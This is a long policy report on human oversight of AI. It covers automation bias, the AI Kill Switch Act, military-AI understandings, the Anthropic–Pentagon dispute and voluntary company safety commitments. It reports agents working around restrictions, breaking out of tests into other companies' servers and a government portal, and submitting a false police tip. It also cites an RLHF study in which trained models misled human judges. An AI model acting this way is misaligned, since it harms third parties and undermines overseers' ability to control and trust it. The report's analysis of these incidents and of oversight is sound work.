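None of these experiments involved language models, whose mistakes can be unusually persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after training on human approval, a common way to make chatbots more helpful. People judging whether answers were correct accepted wrong ones more often from the trained models, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming tasks. The training had made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The participants had between three and ten minutes to judge each answer, and a reviewer with only 30 seconds would presumably make more mistakes.

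*Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues, tested rough versions of two remedies in Article 14 by training some participants to recognise automation bias and having some work in pairs. The training made people less likely to follow bad advice from the computer, but it did not help them notice events that the computer did not flag. Pairs did no better than individuals. This is only weak evidence against the EU's rule on biometric matches, because the rule requires two separate checks and the pairs worked together.

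Students in a simulator differ greatly from trained staff checking refunds, so none of these figures carries over directly, but the experiments do suggest some inexpensive improvements. Reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the machine's, which is roughly what the Doctors Not AI Act would require. Companies could also borrow a method from airports, where software inserts pictures of fake weapons into x-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure how many weapons they miss. An agent service could likewise add known bad actions to its review queue and replace the 80% with a measured figure.

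### What Chinese officials mean by "controllable"

Xi Jinping said at the White House in September 2026 that AI development should be "always under human control", which suggested some openness to limits, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

The phrase was already standard in Chinese policy. In 2021 an expert committee under China's science ministry published ethical norms for AI that used almost the same words. Under these norms, people should be free to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction with an AI system or halt its operation at any time. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 repeated the phrase and called on developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict. Of the three arrangements, the 2021 norms are closest to a stop. They give people a right to make decisions for themselves but don't require anyone to approve each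 action.

"Controllable" (*kekong*) also has a different meaning in Chinese documents. When officials call for technology that is "independent and controllable", they mean that foreign governments can't cut off the supply. Xi used both meanings at a Politburo study session in April 2025. He wanted AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, and he wanted China to build an independent and controllable base of chips and software. A reader who sees only "controllable" in a translation may not be able to tell whether the writer is worried about losing control of AI or about American export controls.

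China's regulation of AI involves a third kind of control, the state's control over companies and what their systems publish. The 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to stop their services from producing illegal content and to report it. Fudan University lists those rules as part of China's effort to coordinate development and security, and in the same passage quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control "at all times". Chinese officials seem to regard state control and human control as one policy, in which the humans in control include regulators as well as users.

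Xi returned to the theme when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's foreign ministry, he urged the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) pointed out that the ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism agreed by the leaders.

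### The Trump–Xi understanding on military decisions

The Americans described a more definite result. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding. Whenever SI makes a military decision of any kind, he said, humans should "always be involved", and SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported the remarks.

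Bessent's two statements set different standards. One covers every military decision that AI makes. The other, from later in the interview, is only that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. He did not define "major". A missile-defence system that fires at an incoming rocket within seconds might breach the first standard but comply with the second.

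The word "involved" is just as vague. Suppose software proposes 200 targets and an officer approves each one after 20 seconds. A human was involved in every decision, but the experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect the officer to catch the wrong targets. An officer who sets the software's general instructions in the morning and reads a report in the evening is also, in a sense, involved.

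The understanding between Trump and Xi on human control of military AI has no public text, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work. Nobody has described how one country would check the other's compliance, which would be difficult because it would mean looking inside the other's command systems. The terminology could also cause confusion. The White House said after the September summit that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Most specialists use that term only for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, so a government that wanted a loophole could argue that the understanding doesn't cover existing AI.

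The two countries had reached a narrower and clearer agreement in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That decision is rare and easy to identify, whereas military staff use software to make a very large number of smaller decisions every day.

The new understanding could still be useful if officials fill in the details. At the September summit, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a channel would at least let one side ask the other whether a person had ordered an attack.

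### Who could order a shutdown?

No American law specifies who may order a company to shut down an AI system that has gone wrong. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on the subject on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. At the end of November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

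The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary of homeland security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. It could require the company to suspend particular accounts, end all user access, stop the model from answering or shut the system down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell its users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The agency would then verify compliance.

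The bill covers AI systems trained with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others, for example as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue requirement would leave out a model launched this year, since it earned nothing last year. The department would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days, and could close that gap then.

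The secretary could act only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

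Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) describes the kill switch power as applying to systems that can cause "catastrophic harm", but the bill's text also covers concealment that harms nobody. It is less clear whether the bill covers an agent that breaks a rule to finish its assigned task. The definition of losing control includes altering safety restrictions without permission, but only as an example of pursuing an unintended goal. In a case like that of Mythos 5.1, which worked around broken permission checks to finish a user's task, a company could argue that only the method was unintended.

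The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Because the Hugging Face break-in began in an internal OpenAI test, TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* observed that the bill might not cover the event that helped prompt it. The government could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and a model that has reached another company's servers has left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the break-in falls under that term.

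A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the secretary didn't reply within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. These terms favour speed, which makes sense if a system is doing damage quickly, but a mistaken or politically motivated order could keep a service offline for weeks. Still, the bill would give companies more protection than Anthropic had in June, since the secretary would have to report each order and the reasons for it to Congress.

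When asked about the OpenAI incident in late July, Trump said "We're looking at controls" but added that he didn't want to restrict companies so much that the United States fell behind China (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*).

### Three incidents with agents

Mitchell reported that the models that broke into Hugging Face carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. That averages about one every 25 seconds. A person who spent 30 seconds checking each action would have fallen behind even without sleeping. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released.

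The power to shut a model down is of little use to a developer that doesn't know what the model is doing. OpenAI ran the test and owned the models, but by its own account, CFO Dive reported, Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected the attack and stopped it on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July, eight days after the last recorded action, and promised better containment and monitoring.

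Hugging Face had the staff and tools to notice an intruder, but the Australian government took longer to learn of a smaller incident. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". For at least two months, Australian officials could not look for further damage or demand that OpenAI change its methods. The AI Kill Switch Act would not necessarily have helped them, because it requires companies to report a covered incident within 15 days to the American homeland security secretary rather than to the victim.

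Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 9 October 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so the police's filter apparently caught it long before Anthropic reported it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) covered the incident, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

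Anthropic suspended live internet access for all of its internal evaluations, which prevents a test from reaching somebody else's website whether or not a reviewer is watching. But it did so only after finding the earlier actions, and the suspension didn't cover ordinary internal use, where some of them had occurred.

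## Can a developer limit what a government does with its model?

Anthropic could cut its own tests off from the internet, but once the Claude models it supplied to the US military were running on the Pentagon's systems, it couldn't see what anyone typed into them, change them or turn them off. The two limits on military use that mattered most to the company existed only in a contract. When the Pentagon asked Anthropic to delete them, the company refused, and the dispute has since gone through two federal courts.

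### What a usage policy can enforce

A usage policy is a contract term that the customer accepts in return for access, so using the model for a forbidden purpose breaks the contract. In the Pentagon's case, the companies whose platforms carried Claude had agreed to the policy.

With a hosted service, the developer can enforce its usage policy directly. If the furniture shop broke that policy, the developer could suspend the shop's account the same day. Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security work. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026) describes a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

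If Anthropic had learned of a breach, it could have ended the agreement, refused to supply the next model or sued. Refusing the next model would have hurt the Pentagon most over time, because nobody can patch a Claude model like ordinary software, and Anthropic has to train a replacement instead. But the installed model would have kept working in the meantime. A lawsuit would have been slow, and when the government breaks a contract, American courts usually award money instead of ordering it to stop. The financial cost to Anthropic of a secret surveillance programme would be hard to estimate, and it is unclear how the company would find out about one.

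A limit built into the model applies even if nobody would have discovered the forbidden use, but it can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts although nobody had broken a contract. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to get the model working for the agency. A contract term would have blocked neither the agency's legitimate work nor a forbidden use.

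### How the Pentagon got its exceptions

Developers can relax a usage policy for customers they trust. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon had fewer restrictions than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had accepted both prohibitions for some time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

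That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the talks. He considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

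The two sides also disagreed about what an exception would involve. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for one. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael later described it as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He had a point, since an officer who must phone a supplier during an operation is asking for permission. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

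Michael was also worried because an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

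### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 9 January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of military contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

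Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The government later conceded that no statute allowed him to order that.

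Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two laws. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received one before. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Congress lets only the federal appeals court in Washington hear challenges under one of the two laws. The California court suspended the government's measures on 26 March. The Washington court refused to do the same in April and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", MeriTalk reported. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of bans would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

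### Two laws and two rulings

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. The law at issue concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read it as covering secret acts, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticising them, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

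The government's account of the danger changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not do this, and the government did not rebut the evidence. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to install it.

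The D.C. Circuit in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerned a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the opinion, this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, whatever the person's motives. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well. It dismissed the company's argument that it had no remote switch, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using an old one forever.

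| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by anyone, whatever the motive |
| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unconstitutional | Lawful, since Anthropic could respond afterwards |
| Result | The court set aside the designation | The other designation stands |

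The rulings are partly compatible because they concern different laws, and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The rulings' accounts of why the Pentagon acted are harder to reconcile. Michael's memo gives some support to both accounts. In it, he objects to Anthropic's terms, but he also says the risk increased when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

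The majority read the 2018 law so broadly that it could cover any AI developer, because all of them shape their models through training. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive, since it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

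Still, the Pentagon cannot fully inspect what a developer has trained into a model. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin thought the Pentagon's testing adequately addressed this problem, at least without evidence that it had failed.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all of the Washington court's judges to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The judges had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that they would probably agree to rehear the case. He pointed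 to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

The Pentagon's contractors may not use Claude on defence contracts. Other parts of the government can still use it, and some have worked closely with Anthropic throughout. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos by mid-April.

### What OpenAI accepted

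OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor that had just taken his customer, but the two companies' positions do differ. OpenAI's contract bans only deliberate domestic spying, while Amodei had also warned that a model might gather more about Americans than anyone had asked for.

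OpenAI relies more on limits outside the contract's wording, namely the model's own safeguards and the continued involvement of its staff with security clearances. If these limits work as described, OpenAI should know more than Anthropic did about how the military uses its models.

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Any company that sells AI to the Pentagon should now expect to sign an "any lawful use" clause. A supplier can still add a ban on surveillance to such a contract, but the ban would contradict the clause if it forbade anything the law allows.

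### What the procurement rules say now

Hegseth's January order applies only to the Pentagon. On 6 June, Trump extended the policy to the whole national security establishment in a memorandum described in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). The memorandum lets the government end contracts with technology suppliers that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. Klare interprets this as an attempt to prevent another dispute like the one with Anthropic.

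The same memorandum forbids officials from using advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens. This resembles one of the two assurances Anthropic wanted, but it doesn't cover surveillance that is legal because Congress never anticipated it, which was Amodei's main worry. The executive branch wrote both documents by itself, so a later president can replace the memorandum without asking Congress or any supplier.

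### Who should decide?

The best argument for the government is that voters can remove a president who misuses the military's tools, while nobody elected Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, filed a brief for the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system. That uncertainty would grow if the military relied on five suppliers, each with a different list of forbidden uses.

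A supplier can justify refusing a use when its objection is about what its product can do. A company that builds a crane to lift ten tonnes can refuse to approve a twelve-tonne load without taking over the building site. Amodei made this kind of argument against autonomous weapons, and he knew more about Claude's failures than the Pentagon did. His argument against mass surveillance relied more on his judgement that the law is out of date. In a democracy, Congress should decide when to update the law, though a company may still refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong.

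The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon "makes military decisions", and he repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. The Pentagon could have accepted that offer. In court, it argued that if it had only stopped buying Claude, the model would have remained in other contractors' products. But Michael's memo had not mentioned this concern, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already seem to deal with risky subcontractors.

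### What the courts haven't decided

Neither ruling requires the government to buy a model that comes with conditions. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and her ruling lets agencies end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Both courts treated the company's public advocacy as protected speech. But unless the full Washington court changes the result, a supplier that insists on a condition risks losing much more than the sale. CCIA is a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the decision for leaving contractors unsure what counts as a supply-chain risk. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

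The courts did not have to decide how far a usage limit binds a government that has agreed to it, because the dispute was about Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits, not a breach of them. They also didn't decide whether Hegseth could have carried out his other threat and used the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without restrictions. If he could, a supplier's right to decline would give it little protection in a dispute the government cared about.

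It is also unclear how the 2018 law applies to limits built into a model. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse requests to select human targets, and tells the Pentagon about this before the sale. The Pentagon could buy a different model. But under the majority's reading, it could perhaps also call the refusal a manipulation that denies the product's function, and exclude the developer from all defence work done by the Pentagon's contractors.

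## What have AI companies promised, and have they kept their promises?

A usage policy limits what a developer's customers may do. Since 2023, developers have also made public promises about their own conduct, usually at events hosted by governments and most recently at one hosted by a king. Most of the leading American companies have joined at least one of four sets of these promises.

| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | September 2026 accord | Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 |
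|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16, in three groups | 16 at first, later 20 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and others |
| Notable absences | xAI and all Chinese developers | Apple, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Microsoft, Amazon | Unclear, since there is no list of signatories |
| Main promise | Eight practices, from testing to watermarks | A published plan with limits on risk | Four layers of control and audit | Ten statements of values |
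| Dates | None; to last until regulation replaces them | Plans due by February 2025 | None at first; five set in December | None |
| Who checks | Nobody appointed | Nobody appointed | An auditor that each company hires, and its own board | Nobody appointed |

### Eight commitments, until further notice

President Joe Biden's White House announced the first set on 21 July 2023 with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, among them Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. They committed to:

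1. test their systems before release, with outsiders as well as staff, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights against theft, including theft by insiders;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images, such as watermarks;
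6. publish what their systems can and can't do, and which uses suit them;
7. prioritise research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with society's biggest problems.

Some of these promises are easy to check. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report on its latest model. But a company that pays for one study of bias can claim to prioritise such research, and that claim would be hard to disprove.

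The scope is also unclear. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", which included GPT-4. If the frontier means the best models of 2023, these commitments cover nearly every important model today. If it moves as models improve, a company could release a model slightly weaker than the best on the market and skip the tests without breaking its commitments.

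The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed none, so the commitments still apply as written, although the president who obtained them left office in January 2025. A few weeks later, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to them.

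### Seoul and the Paris deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories were more international this time and included Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, whose open model Hugging Face later used to investigate its break-in.

The Seoul text repeated most of the 2023 list and added a much stronger promise. Each company would decide in advance what level of risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. If it couldn't, it would not develop or deploy the model. The other three sets of promises have no condition for stopping. But each company chooses its own limit, so it can keep this promise by setting the limit high.

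The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish these plans, now called safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve of them a month later in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By then 20 companies had signed, so eight had not published a framework. xAI was counted among the twelve, though it had published only a draft. It promised to revise the draft within three months but took about six.

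Signatories had also promised to be open about how they assessed risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published no account of its safety tests for about three weeks, and the first account was short. That August, Time magazine reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused Google of breaking its promise. Google said it was meeting its public commitments. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a new model, so neither side could prove the other wrong.

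### The September 2026 accord

*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, got the idea for the next set of promises while talking to the House speaker, Mike Johnson, at the state dinner for Xi Jinping. He discussed it with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent round a draft before President Trump's lunch for AI executives on 29 September. Huang and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text.

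Trump published the result as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI. The document is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", the name Duball uses in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Six companies signed. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch. Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments.

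The text fills about a page. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), during both training and deployment. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
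2. **An internal team.** Its job is to check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and make sure that somebody fixes what they find.

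If an agent gets out of an internal test and starts probing another company's servers, as OpenAI's did in July, the first layer should raise an alarm. If it doesn't, the internal team should discover that the alarm is broken, and if they miss it, the auditor should catch it. The directors then make sure the alarm is fixed.

Banks and other large companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee. But financial auditors work from published accounting standards, and no comparable standards exist for an AI developer's controls. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and good practice. Until those standards exist, an auditor can say whether a company follows its own procedures but has little basis for judging whether they are good enough.

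The accord leaves out several promises the same companies made earlier. Its four layers don't include protecting model weights or labelling AI-generated images, and they don't set a level of risk at which a company must stop. The auditor and the internal team report to the board and have no duty to tell the public what they found. The 2023 list, however, didn't cover boards or mention alignment by name.

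### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", but, as Duball observed, nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump seemed content with that, and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" by the companies. Earlier the same day, he had promised that the government would not support calls for "guardrails" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

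A moral obligation can still affect what a company does, particularly when the president has also signed the agreement. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The agreement also states, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

It is harder to say how much the accord changes, because Rugaber and colleagues pointed out that the companies were already doing some of what it asks or had promised to. The day before the lunch, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks "is still under discussion".

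Zuckerberg called it "a start". That seems fair as a description of the text, which when he signed it had no dates at all.

### The dates announced on 3 December

The administration made its AI task force, officially called the Super Intelligence Force, responsible for the follow-up. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for its work, and commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. The window closes in mid-February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. One of his vice chairs, Emil Michael, now helps supervise a promise made by Anthropic. Michael is the Pentagon official who led the talks with the company that ended in a lawsuit.

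On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The White House then published five commitments with dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Date | What each company committed to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How many people, and whether they can delay a release |
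| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see, and when the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How long the timeline may be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Who decides that a standard is high enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What follows if it doesn't meet |

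There is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it a two-year contract and still meet the deadline for hiring one. Even an auditor who starts at once will have to wait a month for the minimum standards, which aren't due until the end of January. If the board committee holds its first review on time, it will probably have no audit to discuss.

The commitment on the committee has the softest wording of the five. The companies "will aim to" have it meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. "Independent" also needs a definition. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so any director on Meta's committee depends on him for re-election.

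The September accord is about models that access systems in *unintended* ways, whereas the December statement refers to *unexpected* ways. The difference could matter for a developer whose agents have broken out of tests several times, because it could hardly call another escape unexpected, even if it didn't intend it.

Reporters disagreed about how firm the dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them "binding deadlines", while Stan describes the pledges as voluntary. LaCasse adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one, so "binding" is too strong a word. In early December none of the dates had passed, so it was too early to tell whether the companies would meet them.

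### Ten principles at Buckingham Palace

The day after the White House published its dates, King Charles III held a reception at Buckingham Palace for the Dumfries House Principles. They are named after the Scottish estate where he had met AI executives in September. Constantin (2026) reported in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs private discussions on international affairs, developed the text in confidential talks with the participants.

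Most of the ten principles are hard to disagree with: AI should serve people and the environment, its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and frontier development should be cautious. Some of the details are more specific. According to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), the accountability principle implies that anyone facing a very serious decision about their health, education or legal case could appeal to a person if AI had played a part in it. Outsiders could notice if a company broke that promise.

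The text contains a weaker commitment to human control than some reports implied. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) described the principles as requiring that humans always control the technology. The heading that Thesis9 reproduces is about *accountability*, and only where the stakes are "ultimate". Accountability does not guarantee control, because an executive can be accountable for an accident that nobody could have stopped.

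It isn't clear who has promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse, citing the BBC, refers to companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. But *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) calls the companies' representatives "participants", and *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the principles carry no list of signatories. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) says only that the principles were "developed with" the companies. A company that helped draft the principles and sent a representative to the event can therefore later say that it never signed them.

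The Ditchley Foundation says it did not set out to prescribe a regulatory system. It offers the principles as values and limits "against which we might judge our choices". The principles have no deadlines, and nobody is responsible for checking whether companies follow them. Journalists and campaigners will most likely quote them back at companies, as people have done with earlier promises.

### How 16 companies scored on the 2023 commitments

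*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) is the most systematic check so far, and it covers the oldest promises. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a specific practice that a company might have disclosed, and looked for public evidence of each practice at each of the 16 companies.

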